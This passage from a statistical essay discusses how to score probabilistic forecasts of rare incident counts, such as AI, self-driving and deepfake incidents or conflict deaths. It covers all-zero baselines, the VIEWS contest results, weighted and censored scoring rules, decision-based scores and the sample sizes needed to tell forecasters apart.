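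| Forecaster | Calibration penalty | Reward for telling months apart | Fixed part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.174 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.417 |
| Poisson with mean 0.6 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.244 |
| Near-perfect | 0.006 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.006 |

The same split works for the RPS, one threshold at a time.

Forecasts based on past frequencies are calibrated only if the future resembles the past, which Gneiting and colleagues compare to a stable climate. Deepfake incidents rose from 0.2 a month to 13.2, so a forecaster relying on the early years would have kept giving about an 82% chance of an empty month long after empty months had become very unlikely. For a steadier series, such as self-driving car incidents, past frequencies will pass most calibration checks, and to beat them a forecaster has to know something about which months will be worse. The near-perfect forecaster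 has that knowledge, but would rank behind the Poisson forecaster on calibration alone, because they gave a 10% chance of an incident in each of seven months and none occurred.

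## Why is a forecast of all zeros so hard to beat?

On the example series, the Poisson forecast has a much better ranked probability score (RPS) than the all-zero forecast, 0.39 against 0.58. That margin depends on how often incidents happen, and when they are rare enough, even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities scores almost the same as one who always forecasts zero.

### What knowing the odds is worth

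Call a forecast perfect if it states the true probability of every count. A perfect forecaster in this sense knows the odds but not what will happen. In its second form, the RPS is E|Y − y| − ½ · E|Y − Y′|, with Y and Y′ drawn from the forecast. If the forecast is perfect, y is one more draw from the same distribution, so on average the first term equals E|Y − Y′|. Subtracting the second term leaves

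½ · E|Y − Y′|

A perfect forecaster's expected penalty is half the mean gap between two independent draws from the true distribution. The all-zero forecast's penalty is the observed count y, which averages to the rate μ.

If a month has one incident with probability p and otherwise none, two random draws from that distribution differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A forecaster who knows p has an expected penalty of half that, or p − p², while the all-zero forecaster's is p. Knowing p therefore lowers the expected penalty by p², which is a fraction p of the all-zero score. When the chance of an incident is 1%, the improvement is 1%.

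For two independent draws from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, half the mean gap is μ · e^(−2μ) · [I₀(2μ) + I₁(2μ)], where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most statistical software can calculate.

| Incidents a month | Expected RPS, always 0 | Expected RPS, perfect forecast | Advantage of the perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.772 | 61% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.381 | 36.5% |
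| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |

In a month with one incident, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets an RPS of 0.98, barely better than the RPS of 1 for a forecaster who gave it no chance.

A forecaster can easily lose such a small advantage. When at most one incident can occur, reporting a chance of q when the truth is p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty, so anyone who reports more than twice the true chance does worse on average than the all-zero forecast. Hegre and colleagues illustrate the CRPS, the continuous version of the same score, with a forecast that gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Its penalty is 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people do. If 101 people died in one month out of a hundred and nobody died in the others, this forecast would average 1.82 and the all-zero forecast 1.01, even though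 the all-zero forecast gave no warning of the deaths.

The Brier score for "any incident or none" behaves the same way. The log score penalizes an all-zero forecast more heavily. If every entry must meet the 0.1% minimum suggested earlier, the perfect forecaster's advantage over an all-zero forecast adjusted to meet it is about 67% at 0.6 incidents a month, and still about 18% at 0.01. A different minimum would change these percentages.

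### Raw scores and skill scores

A raw RPS mainly reflects how often incidents happen. The perfect forecast for a category with 0.01 incidents a month has an RPS about 1/38 of that of the perfect forecast for a category with 0.6. So we can use raw scores to compare forecasters on the same months, but not to compare one category or year with another.

The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures proportional improvement over a baseline. The last column of the table shows the highest skill that someone who knows only the rate can expect when the baseline is the all-zero forecast. At 0.01 incidents a month this maximum is 1%, which would be a poor skill at 0.6 incidents a month. The Poisson forecast has a skill of 34% on the example series.

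Forecasters can do better if they know which categories incidents are concentrated in. When many categories average 0.01 incidents a month and all have the same rate, the highest expected skill is 1%. If, with the same average, all the incidents come from 2% of the categories, each with a rate of 0.5, and the forecaster knows which ones, the highest expected skill is 33%.

Skill scores are also undefined when no incidents occur, because they divide by the all-zero forecast's score, which is then 0. Every forecast that gave an incident any chance does worse than the all-zero forecast in such a period. At a rate of 0.1 incidents a month, 30% of years have no incidents, and at 0.01 a month, 89% have none. In a contest that covers one category for one year, a forecaster who gave the correct probabilities for the rarer kind of event would therefore usually lose to the all-zero forecast.

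### The second VIEWS contest

The second VIEWS contest, unlike the first, asked for whole distributions. Using data up to April 2024, teams forecast how many deaths in state-based conflict (conflict involving at least one government) the Uppsala Conflict Data Program would record in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They could forecast for all countries, for map grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Since one year provides little evidence, they also supplied forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, made from data up to the previous October. Thirteen teams entered 24 models.

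According to Hegre and colleagues, 87% of the country-months and 99% of the grid-cell-months have no deaths. The CRPS was the main score, and the binned log score and the 90% interval score were secondary. This time the organisers scored deaths rather than their logarithms, partly because Hegre and colleagues expected that to reward models that "inch up away from 0". The interval score cannot reward such models in most grid cells, where the 90% interval is 0 to 0.

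The organisers also scored several simple baselines on the years 2018 to 2023:

| Baseline | CRPS, countries | Log score, countries | CRPS, grid cells | Log score, grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 56.84 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Last known month, with Poisson spread | 158.16 | 1.14 | 2.15 | 0.13 |
| Last 12 months in the same place | 49.36 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Last 12 months in the cell and its neighbours | – | – | 0.45 | 0.09 |
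| Random draws from the past 20 years, all places pooled | 56.17 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

For countries, treating the last 12 monthly counts as equally likely outcomes beats the all-zero forecast by 13% on the CRPS and by 59% on the log score. For grid cells, the same method loses to all zeros on the CRPS, which is why Hegre and colleagues call the all-zero model "hard to beat" at that level. They say that including the neighbouring cells does "considerably better" than all zeros, which is fair for the log score, but on the CRPS the difference is only about 0.2%.

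The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which ran the contest, reported that a simple baseline was still leading at both country and grid level as of February 2025, partway through the forecast year. This was the version of its "Conflictology" baseline based on the last 12 months. At country level, two entries followed closely: Randahl and Vegelius's model, in which countries move between defined states of conflict, and Brandt's Bayesian negative binomial model. At grid level, the next best entries were tree-based models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich.

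The contest closed in 2025, and the organisers published the monthly and overall results on a public leaderboard (PRIO, *VIEWS-PIN*, 2026). *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that built the Munich models, reports that the models finished first among all contributions at grid level. The organisers' baselines were not contributions, so this ranking alone doesn't show that the models beat Conflictology.

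### A small lead over zero

The Munich models work like a hurdle model. For each cell and month, one algorithm estimates the chance of any deaths, and another, trained only on months with deaths, gives a distribution for how many. If the chance is 5%, the forecast consists of 50 draws from that distribution and 950 zeros. The team built a version trained on the whole area, one that combines six regional models, and a mixture of the two. The first and last did about equally well and the regional one slightly worse. These are the CRPS values for the version trained on the whole area, with two baselines:

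| Year | All zeros | Last 12 months, cell and neighbours | Munich model | Lead over all zeros | Skill against all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1473 | 0.1300 | 0.0144 | 10.0% |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1068 | 0.1010 | 0.0144 | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1230 | 0.1180 | 0.0139 | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9279 | 0.9246 | 0.0152 | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1311 | 1.1274 | 0.0101 | 0.9% |
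| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2499 | 0.2147 | 0.0089 | 4.0% |

The model beats both baselines every year. Its raw score was almost nine times as bad in 2022 as in 2018 because of the wars of 2022. The CRPS of the all-zero forecast is the average number of deaths per cell-month, and the model's own CRPS has a correlation of 0.99998 with the yearly death toll across the six years. The log score mostly follows the number of cell-months with any deaths (correlation 0.98). Mittermaier and colleagues warn against comparing either score across years.

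The skill score does not solve this problem. Between 2020 and 2021 the model's skill fell from 10.5% to 1.6%, although its lead over all zeros, measured in deaths, grew slightly. The skill fell because a few enormous death tolls, which no forecast came close to, inflated the denominator. The average skill also depends on the method. Averaging the six yearly skills gives about 7%, while averaging the scores first and then dividing gives about 3%. Reporting the difference between the two scores avoids this choice. Measured that way, the model's lead was nearly constant for four years.

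To find out whether such small differences matter, Mittermaier and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. For each year, they generated 157,320 artificial outcomes with the real share of cell-months with deaths, about 0.8% in 2018 and 1.1% in 2023. They drew the death tolls from a smoothed version of the real distribution below 1,000.
2. They gave every outcome an ideal forecast, a Poisson distribution centred on the death toll that was about to occur.
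3. They then spoiled the forecasts, by swapping some of those for cells with deaths with all-zero forecasts from other cells, and by shifting their centres at random by up to 50 deaths.

Without the random shifts, the CRPS for 2018 was 0.007 when every forecast was in the right place and 0.172 when only 10% were. Each ten-point drop in this "accuracy" added 0.018 in 2018 and 0.027 in 2023. The team's best models beat the best baseline by 0.007 on average, which equals about four points of accuracy in 2018 and just under three in 2023. If the forecasts are also noisy, accuracy affects the score less, so the same lead equals more points.

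Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that the improvement is not just random variation. The simulation supports only part of this. It shows that a small gap in CRPS can reflect a noticeable difference in forecast quality, but it doesn't show how often a gap that size would arise by chance. The simulation also leaves out the extreme death tolls of 2021 and 2022, when the real scores were outside the simulated range.

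An all-zero forecast also does well in the simulation because it is penalized only for the deaths it misses. A forecast that puts deaths in the wrong cell is penalized twice, once for the deaths it missed and once for the false alarm elsewhere. By my calculation from the simulation's set-up, the all-zero forecast would score about as well as one that got every death toll exactly right but put roughly half of them in the wrong cells.

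### Winning where there was violence

Mittermaier and colleagues also scored their model and five baselines separately for each country and year, ranked the six, and averaged the ranks. This table gives the average ranks on the CRPS, where 1 is best:

| Forecast | All countries | Countries with deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| Munich model | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| All zeros | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Last known month, with Poisson spread | 2.60 | 4.24 |
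| Last 12 months in the same cell | 2.38 | 3.55 |
| Last 12 months, cell and neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 |
| Past 20 years, random draws | 4.85 | 3.91 |

Over all countries, the all-zero forecast ranked first, and the model that won the grid-level contest ranked fifth out of six. Of the 80 countries, 32 had no deaths in any of the six years, and at least 39 had none in each year. The model always gives deaths some probability above zero, so in a peaceful country it ranks last while the baselines generally tie for first. The difference may be only a ten-thousandth of a death, but the ranking ignores its size.

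Where deaths occurred, the model has the best average rank on all three scores. Its lead over the all-zeros forecast is widest on the log score (1.55 against 2.70) and small on the interval score (2.58 against 2.68). Mittermaier and colleagues argue that these cases matter most to users, though choosing which cases to score by their outcomes has its own risks.

Predicting mostly zeros didn't always help the model. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its draws were zeros, but many people died. That forecast's CRPS is almost the same as an all-zero forecast's.

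### Which baselines should a contest include?

A contest on rare incidents should include an all-zero baseline, because its RPS shows how much of everyone's penalty comes simply from the number of incidents. It should include other baselines too. In the VIEWS country data, copying the last 12 months improved the CRPS by 13% without any modelling. If the all-zero forecast had been the only baseline, a team could have received credit for that improvement just by copying.

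No baseline was the strongest throughout. In the grid data, the cell-and-neighbours baseline beat all zeros from 2019 to 2022 but did worse in 2018 and 2023. Repeating the last known month did worst by far. Its CRPS for 2023 was 9.75, about 44 times that of the all-zero forecast, because it repeated October 2022's level of violence for the whole year. It is also a poor choice for sparse incident counts because the last month usually has no incidents, which makes the baseline an all-zero forecast.

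A contest on AI incidents could reasonably use four baselines:

- all zeros
- a Poisson distribution with the category's long-run rate
- the last 12 monthly counts as equally likely outcomes
- the last 12 monthly counts of several similar categories, pooled

The pooled baseline matters most for the rarest categories, because a baseline that copies a 12-month history with no incidents can only predict zero. Similar categories can serve the same purpose as neighbouring cells in the conflict data.

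Organisers should also publish the baselines before the contest opens. After its contest had started, the VIEWS team added the two baselines based on the last 12 months, on the advice of its scoring committee, and so didn't use them to judge the entries. One team, Drauz and Becker, had built its entry on the same idea from the beginning.

Baselines also need to be processed the same way as the entries. Mittermaier and colleagues give the 12-month baseline a log score of 0.86 for 2018, while Hegre and colleagues give 0.08 for the same baseline, year and grid. Hegre and colleagues expand the 12 draws to 1,000 before adding one to each of the 11 bins, so the added draws hardly matter. Mittermaier and colleagues apparently did not expand them, so even when all 12 draws are correctly zero, only 13 of 23 fall in the right bin, for a penalty of 0.82. This probably explains why the baseline has an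 average rank of 5.88 out of 6 on the log score in their comparison. Mittermaier and colleagues' model still beats the baseline in all six years if Hegre and colleagues' baseline scores are used, but by much less.

### The noise floor

A baseline shows what a forecaster has to beat, while Tichy and colleagues ask how good a score could possibly be. They treat the Poisson distribution as the practical limit in retail, where many customers each have a small, independent chance of buying a product. The expected score of a perfect Poisson forecast is then a noise floor, the part of the penalty that no skill can remove.

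An artificial forecast built from 853,720 daily sales records from the M5 contest shows why the floor matters. It fits the Poisson distribution equally well in every department, yet its average RPS is 0.633 for one food department and 0.182 for one hobby department, which makes the food forecasts look worse. Dividing by average sales gives 0.258 and 0.570, which makes the hobby forecasts look worse. Neither set of forecasts is actually worse, and the scores differ only because food sells faster.

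Their remedy is to group the forecasts by predicted rate and compare the average score in each group with the floor for that rate. Grouping by outcome instead would build hindsight into the comparison. On the example series, the floor for a rate of 0.6 is 0.381 and the Poisson forecast scored 0.386, so almost all of its penalty comes from noise.

They also grade forecasts from "excellent" to "unacceptable" by how much the variance of outcomes exceeds the Poisson variance. At a predicted rate of 10, a variance of 26 is "good" and one of 136 is "unacceptable". To extend the grades to other rates, they write the variance as μ + f · μ^γ, where μ is the predicted rate, f sets the amount of extra variance and γ sets how it grows with the rate. For sparse counts, the choice of γ matters more than the grade. At 0.6 incidents a month, "good" means a variance of 1.56 if γ is 1, while "unacceptable"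 means 1.05 if γ is 2. Incident forecasters can use the floor, but the grades need a different reference point.

The floor depends on the Poisson assumption. If incidents cluster and follow a negative binomial distribution with r = 2, the floor at 0.6 incidents a month rises from 0.381 to 0.413. A forecaster with specific information can also score below the floor, for example after reading about a crash that the database's editors haven't entered yet.

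We can also check a forecast by comparing its ranked probability score (RPS) with the score expected if its probabilities were right. For the all-zero forecast, that expected score is exactly 0, so a single incident proves the forecast wrong, even if it ranks first in a contest.

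## Can one score only the months in which something happened?

Seven of the twelve months in the example series have no incidents, and a forecast of all zeros gets a perfect score in each of them. An evaluator who cares about incidents may therefore want to score only the months in which something happened, much as Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their model in countries with deaths.

Scoring only the months with incidents changes the winner on the example series. Suppose one forecaster gives a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6 every month and another gives one with mean 1.5, which implies 18 incidents in a year that had 7. In the five months with incidents, their log scores add up to 7.96 and 6.05 (lower is better), so the exaggerated forecast wins. Over all twelve months the totals are 12.16 and 16.55, and it loses. It gave each empty month only a 22% chance of being empty, which added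 10.5 to its total over the seven empty months, compared with 4.2 for the other forecaster.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters do best to predict disaster all the time. This problem takes its name from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). One of the paper's examples is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

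They also simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve with a different centre. An honest forecaster used the true centre, and an "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. The extremist's average CRPS was 2.05, far worse than the honest forecaster's 0.46. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. The model that did best over all quarters did worse than a simple baseline when Lerch and colleagues scored only about the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

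Dropping the empty months amounts to multiplying each month's score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, with w = 0 for an empty month and w = 1 otherwise. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the report that minimises the expected penalty for someone who believes P:

P*(y) = w(y) · P(y) / Σ w(k) · P(k)

A forecaster who believes that incident counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6 should therefore drop the 55% probability of zero incidents and scale up the rest, reporting 73% for one incident, 22% for two and 5% for three or more. This forecast implies that every month will have an incident, yet it scores 3.98 on the five eventful months, better than either Poisson forecast.

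Keeping the empty months but giving them less weight still rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of an incident. If a month with incidents counts five times as much as an empty one, a forecaster who believes the chance of an incident is 45% gets the best expected score by reporting 80%, and one who believes it is 5% gets it by reporting 21%.

Grouping average errors by outcome is misleading in a similar way. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that every period with zero sales looks over-forecast, because a forecast of average sales is above zero. If the true rate is 0.6 incidents a month, a forecaster who knows the rate will still be 0.6 too high in every empty month and on average 0.73 too low in the others, so neither gap is a fault in the forecast.

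### Weighting the counts

A sound alternative is to put the weights on the possible counts and score every month. The threshold-weighted RPS is

twRPS(P, y) = Σ w(k) · (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})²

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weight now depends on k, which is the same list of numbers every month, and not on what happened. Each term is still a Brier score for the question "more than k incidents?", so any set of non-negative weights gives a proper score.

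Setting w(0) to 0 and the other weights to 1 concentrates the score on months with two or more incidents. On the example series, the average score is 0.141 for the Poisson forecast with mean 0.6, 0.167 for the all-zero forecast and 0.256 for the Poisson forecast with mean 1.5. The exaggerated forecast, with mean 1.5, scores worst because it is penalized for giving two or more incidents a 44% chance in the ten months when they didn't occur.

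Weights can rise gradually with the outcome instead of being all or nothing, so that every count matters but high counts matter more. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes weights of this kind.

### Whether and how many

The log score needs a different approach, because it looks only at the probability of the count that occurred. Let A be the set of counts that matter, such as "two or more", and let P(A) be the forecast probability of that set. The conditional likelihood score is

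CL(P, y) = −ln(P(y) / P(A)) if y is in A, and 0 otherwise

This is the selective score with the incentive to misreport removed. Brehmer and Gneiting explain that the scorer deletes the probability outside A and scales up the rest, which is the best misreport the forecaster could make, so the forecaster gains nothing by making that change first.

The conditional score is proper, but it ignores P(A). A forecaster who gives an incident a 1% chance and one who gives it a 99% chance score the same as long as they agree on how many incidents there would be if any occurred. The score is also undefined for a forecaster who gave A zero probability, such as the all-zero forecaster. Allen advises against conditional scores when the events of interest are rare.

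The censored likelihood score keeps the missing information:

CSL(P, y) = −ln P(y) if y is in A, and −ln(1 − P(A)) otherwise

The censored likelihood score treats all counts outside a chosen set A as one outcome, "not in A". Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, show that it equals the conditional score plus a log score for whether the count falls in A.

If A is "one or more", the only count outside it is zero, so censoring merges nothing and the censored score is just the ordinary log score. The log score therefore splits exactly into two parts:

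- **Whether:** −ln P(0) in an empty month and −ln(1 − P(0)) in a month with incidents
- **How many:** −ln[P(y) / (1 − P(0))], in months with incidents only

The table gives the totals for the example series, including those for the negative binomial forecast with mean 0.6 and r = 2 and for the forecaster who deletes zero from the Poisson distribution.

| Forecast | Whether (12 months) | How many (5 months) | Log score, all months | Log score, eventful months only |
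|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 0.6 | 8.18 | 3.98 | 12.16 | 7.96 |
| Poisson, mean 1.5 | 11.76 | 4.79 | 16.55 | 6.05 |
| Negative binomial | 8.15 | 4.13 | 12.28 | 8.61 |
| Poisson, mean 0.6, with zero deleted | infinite | 3.98 | infinite | 3.98 |

The Poisson forecast with mean 1.5 is worse on both parts, including the number of incidents in an eventful month. It implies an average of 1.93 incidents in such months, while the Poisson with mean 0.6 implies 1.33 and the actual average was 1.40. It scores better in the last column only because it gave a higher probability to at least one incident happening.

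An evaluator interested in months with incidents can score the forecast of how many occurred on its own, as long as the score for whether any occurred is published beside it. Having both scores also suits hurdle models, which make the two forecasts separately, because it shows which forecast needs improvement.

For a higher threshold, the censored score does differ from the log score. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why someone might want the censored score with a vase of one silver, two orange and three blue balls. One ball is drawn, and only silver wins a prize. Jim believes the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam believes it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam has the better expected log score because she is right about the blue balls, but Jim is right about the chance of winning. Censoring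 merges orange and blue into "not silver", which gives Jim the better expected score.

Researchers disagree about how much this helps in practice. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecast, even in a set-up designed to favour them. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighted scores are meant for people who care only about one region of outcomes and want to ignore a forecast's faults elsewhere. They point out that the simulations compared forecasts with no faults elsewhere.

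Lerch and colleagues also warn that if the threshold is so high that no outcome reaches it, the forecast that gave the least probability to outcomes at or above it scores best. This matters more for sparse counts than their other warning. The example series has no month with three or more incidents, so with A set to "three or more" the all-zero forecast gets a perfect censored score.

### Letting a decision set the weights

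Thresholds and weights are easier to defend if they come from a decision that somebody has to make. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, describe a recipe with three steps:

1. Write down the loss from taking action x when the outcome is y.
2. Find the action that minimises the expected loss according to the forecast.
3. Score the forecast by the loss that this action actually led to.

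The resulting score is proper, because forecasters who report their real beliefs get the action that those beliefs recommend.

**Staffing a response team.** Suppose a company must decide how many investigators to retain each month. Each costs C and can handle one incident, and each incident without an investigator costs L. With x investigators and y incidents, the company pays C · x, plus L · (y − x) if it is short-handed. Subtract C · y, which a company with perfect foresight would pay, and divide by L. What remains is the quantile loss:

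QL(x, y) = (1 − τ) · (x − y) if x ≥ y, and τ · (y − x) if x < y, with τ = 1 − C/L

The best x is the τ-quantile of the forecast, which for counts is the smallest number n such that the probability of n or fewer incidents is at least τ. If an unhandled incident costs five times as much as an investigator, τ is 0.8. Under the Poisson forecast with mean 0.6, the best x is then one investigator, because the probability of zero incidents is 55% and the probability of one or fewer is 88%. The table shows the avoidable costs on the example series, in multiples of C. Dividing them by five gives the total quantile loss.

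| Forecast | Investigators retained | Avoidable cost, all months | Avoidable cost, eventful months only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Poisson, mean 0.6 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| Poisson, mean 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 3 |

Counting only the eventful months again favours exaggeration, because it leaves out the wages of investigators with nothing to do.

At τ = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, so choosing MAE means assuming that an unhandled incident costs only twice as much as an investigator. Averaging the quantile loss over all values of τ gives half the CRPS, so choosing CRPS means weighting every cost ratio C/L equally. Few companies are likely to have such preferences.

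Suppose a warning costs C and prevents a loss L if an incident occurs. Warning is worthwhile if the forecast probability is above C/L. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm costs C and a missed incident costs L − C. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) bases its scores for weather warnings on this rule, with extra weights for the higher warning levels.

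If L is five times C, a warning is due whenever the probability exceeds 20%. The Poisson forecast with mean 0.6 gives "two or more incidents" a 12% chance, so it never leads to a warning. It misses two months at 4C each, for a total of 8C. The Poisson forecast with mean 1.5 gives 44%, so it leads to a warning every month, and its ten false alarms cost 10C. The all-zero forecast also costs 8C, because scoring at a single cost ratio doesn't distinguish a 12% chance from no chance when both are below the threshold.

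Averaging over cost ratios removes this bluntness. If all values of C/L between 0 and 1 count equally, the average penalty (as a share of L) is half the Brier score. Weighting each ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score, so the log score gives far more weight than the Brier score to cases where a missed incident costs hundreds of times as much as a warning.

Some popular measures for warnings leave out quiet periods that the forecaster called correctly, which brings the dilemma back. The critical success index divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. On the example series, warning of an incident every month scores 5/12, or 0.42, and never warning scores 0. Taggart and colleagues point out that the probability threshold for warning that maximises this index depends on the forecaster's own past record, and is lower for less skilled forecasters. Always forecasting the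 event gives the best result on another measure, the extremal dependence score.

A regulator might have a fixed number of investigators to spread over several kinds of incident. Gerding and colleagues studied a similar problem, using forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions to divide a hypothetical 15,000 units of supplies among US states. They scored each model by how much more need its allocation left unmet than a perfectly informed one would have. For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best score on a quantile version of the CRPS had the third-worst allocation score of the ten models. Over 13 weeks the two rankings were broadly similar, though, and no individual model beat dividing the supplies in proportion to population. An allocation score depends only on the relative needs a model forecasts, so doubling its forecast for every kind of incident would not change the score.

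### Who chooses the weights?

One objection is that whoever sets the weights can determine which forecast wins. After seeing the example year, a supporter of the all-zero forecast could count only months with three or more incidents, and that forecast would come first. But with the threshold at two, its censored score is infinite.

The remedy is to fix the weights before the outcomes are known. Gerding and colleagues make this point about their own study, in which they had to reconstruct full distributions from the 23 quantiles each team submitted. They show that this procedure would have been proper if they had announced it beforehand, but is improper when applied afterwards. They suggest that organisers tell forecasters about the score and collect the recommended allocations along with the forecasts. The region of interest can still change from month to month, provided it depends only on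 information available before the month begins, as de Punder and colleagues require.

Fixing the weights early prevents manipulation, but they can still be wrong. When nobody can estimate the costs, Taggart and colleagues suggest weighting each threshold in inverse proportion to how often it was reached in a fixed past period. If 45% of months in that period had at least one incident and 12% had at least two, the higher threshold would get 3.75 times the weight of the lower. If organisers publish every submitted distribution, readers with different costs can calculate their own scores.

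## How many incidents does it take to tell two forecasters apart?

Suppose incidents arrive as a Poisson process at 0.6 a month, and two forecasters compete for a year under the log score. Every month, one forecasts a Poisson distribution with the true rate, and the other forecasts one with half that rate, 0.3. The second forecaster wins in any year with five incidents or fewer, which happens 28% of the time.

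### The sample needed

Let the true rate be L and let the rival forecast a · L. In a month with y incidents, the rival's log score exceeds the honest forecaster's by

D = (a − 1) · L − y · ln a

The factorial terms cancel. A Poisson count has mean L and variance L, so over n months the total gap has

mean = nL · (a − 1 − ln a)

standard deviation = √(nL) · |ln a|

Both depend only on nL, the expected number of incidents. The expected gap reaches two standard errors when

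nL = 4 · [ln a / (a − 1 − ln a)]²

If the rival forecast is half the true rate, ln a is −0.693 and a − 1 − ln a is 0.193, so it takes about 51 incidents to tell the two forecasters apart, whatever L is.

| Rival's forecast | Incidents for a gap of two standard errors | Wait at 0.6 a month | Wait at 0.05 a month | Incidents for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true rate | 11 | 18 months | 18 years | 21 |
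| Half | 51 | 86 months | 86 years | 101 |
| 20% too low | 372 | 52 years | 620 years | 730 |
| 25% too high | 276 | 38 years | 460 years | 542 |
| Double | 20 | 34 months | 34 years | 40 |

Doubling is easier to detect than halving because it costs 0.307 per expected incident instead of 0.193, with the same noise.

If the expected gap is two standard errors, there is still about a 50% chance that the actual gap is smaller than that. The last column therefore uses the formula for an 80% chance of detection that *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) applies to interval forecasts. It replaces the 4 with (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85.

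The self-driving series that Abraham and colleagues collected has 75 incidents in more than ten years. By the two-standard-error criterion, that is enough to detect a constant forecast about 42% too low or 50% too high, but not smaller errors. Clustering raises the requirement from 51 incidents to 67, because the negative binomial that fitted the series (r = 2) has a variance 1.3 times its mean. Telling that negative binomial from a Poisson with the same mean would take roughly 55 years of monthly scores.

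The incident rate is also unlikely to stay constant over the 86 months needed to show that a forecaster had predicted half the true rate. In one regression, Abraham and colleagues estimated that the rate rises 44% every 37 months. If that rise is real, the rate would more than double in that time.

Months with no incidents add little to a comparison of two forecasters. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests of whether two variables are related when one of them records a rare event. With the number of events fixed, enlarging the sample did not raise the tests' power, which stayed between 50% and 60% for two of the standard tests.

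Organisers can check before a contest opens whether they expect enough data to tell the forecasts apart, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends. The paper's simulations use 2,000 to 20,000 map cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, so the expected number of earthquakes is only 2 to 20.

### What can a run of zeros show?

If the rate is L incidents a month, the chance of n empty months in a row is e^(−nL), which falls to about 5% when nL is 3. So after n months without an incident, we can rule out rates above 3/n a month with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Twelve empty months rule out rates above 0.25 a month, and it takes 60 to rule out rates above 0.05.

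The rule holds for a window chosen in advance. At 0.6 incidents a month, five empty months in a row have a 5% chance from any given starting point, but a 128-month series should contain about three such runs. Someone who notices a quiet spell and then applies the rule will often conclude that a technology has become safer when nothing has changed.

A run of zeros can lower the upper bound on the incident rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero, and it separates two low forecasts slowly. In each empty month, a forecast of 0.025 incidents per month scores 0.025 better than a forecast of 0.05 under the log score. After 120 empty months, the data are about 20 times as likely under the lower forecast. But even if the lower forecast is right, there is only about a 5% chance of going 120 months without an incident.

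### Testing a score difference

The usual test comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. Take the difference d between two forecasters' scores in each of n periods, and calculate

DM = √n · (average of d) / (estimated standard deviation of d)

The standard deviation is adjusted for any correlation between scores in neighbouring periods. If the two forecasters are equally good and n is large, DM follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

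On the example series, the Poisson forecast with mean 0.6 has a ranked probability score (RPS) of 0.39 and the all-zero forecast has 0.58. The all-zero forecast does better by 0.22 in each of the seven empty months, but worse by 0.68 in each of the three months with one incident and by 0.93 in each of the two months with two. The average difference is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.50, and the DM statistic is 1.37, so a year of data is not enough to show that the Poisson forecast is better. At a true rate of 0.6 incidents per month, the expected gap reaches two standard errors after about 20 months.

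The test also has a bias that matters for rare events. Coelho studied prediction intervals and extreme quantiles, where the score difference is known in advance unless the outcome falls outside one of the forecasts. The study doesn't cover counts, but they have the same structure, because in a month with no incidents the log-score difference is the difference between the two forecast rates. If no month has an incident and neither forecaster changes their rate, every score difference d is identical, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the DM statistic is infinite in favour of the lower forecast.

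The problem remains even when a few incidents occur. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 incidents a month. Forecasts of 0.025 and 0.088 then have the same expected log score. Over 100 months we expect five incidents. If two or fewer occur, the DM test significantly favours the lower forecast. This happens about 12% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. The test wrongly favours the higher forecast only about 0.5% of the time.

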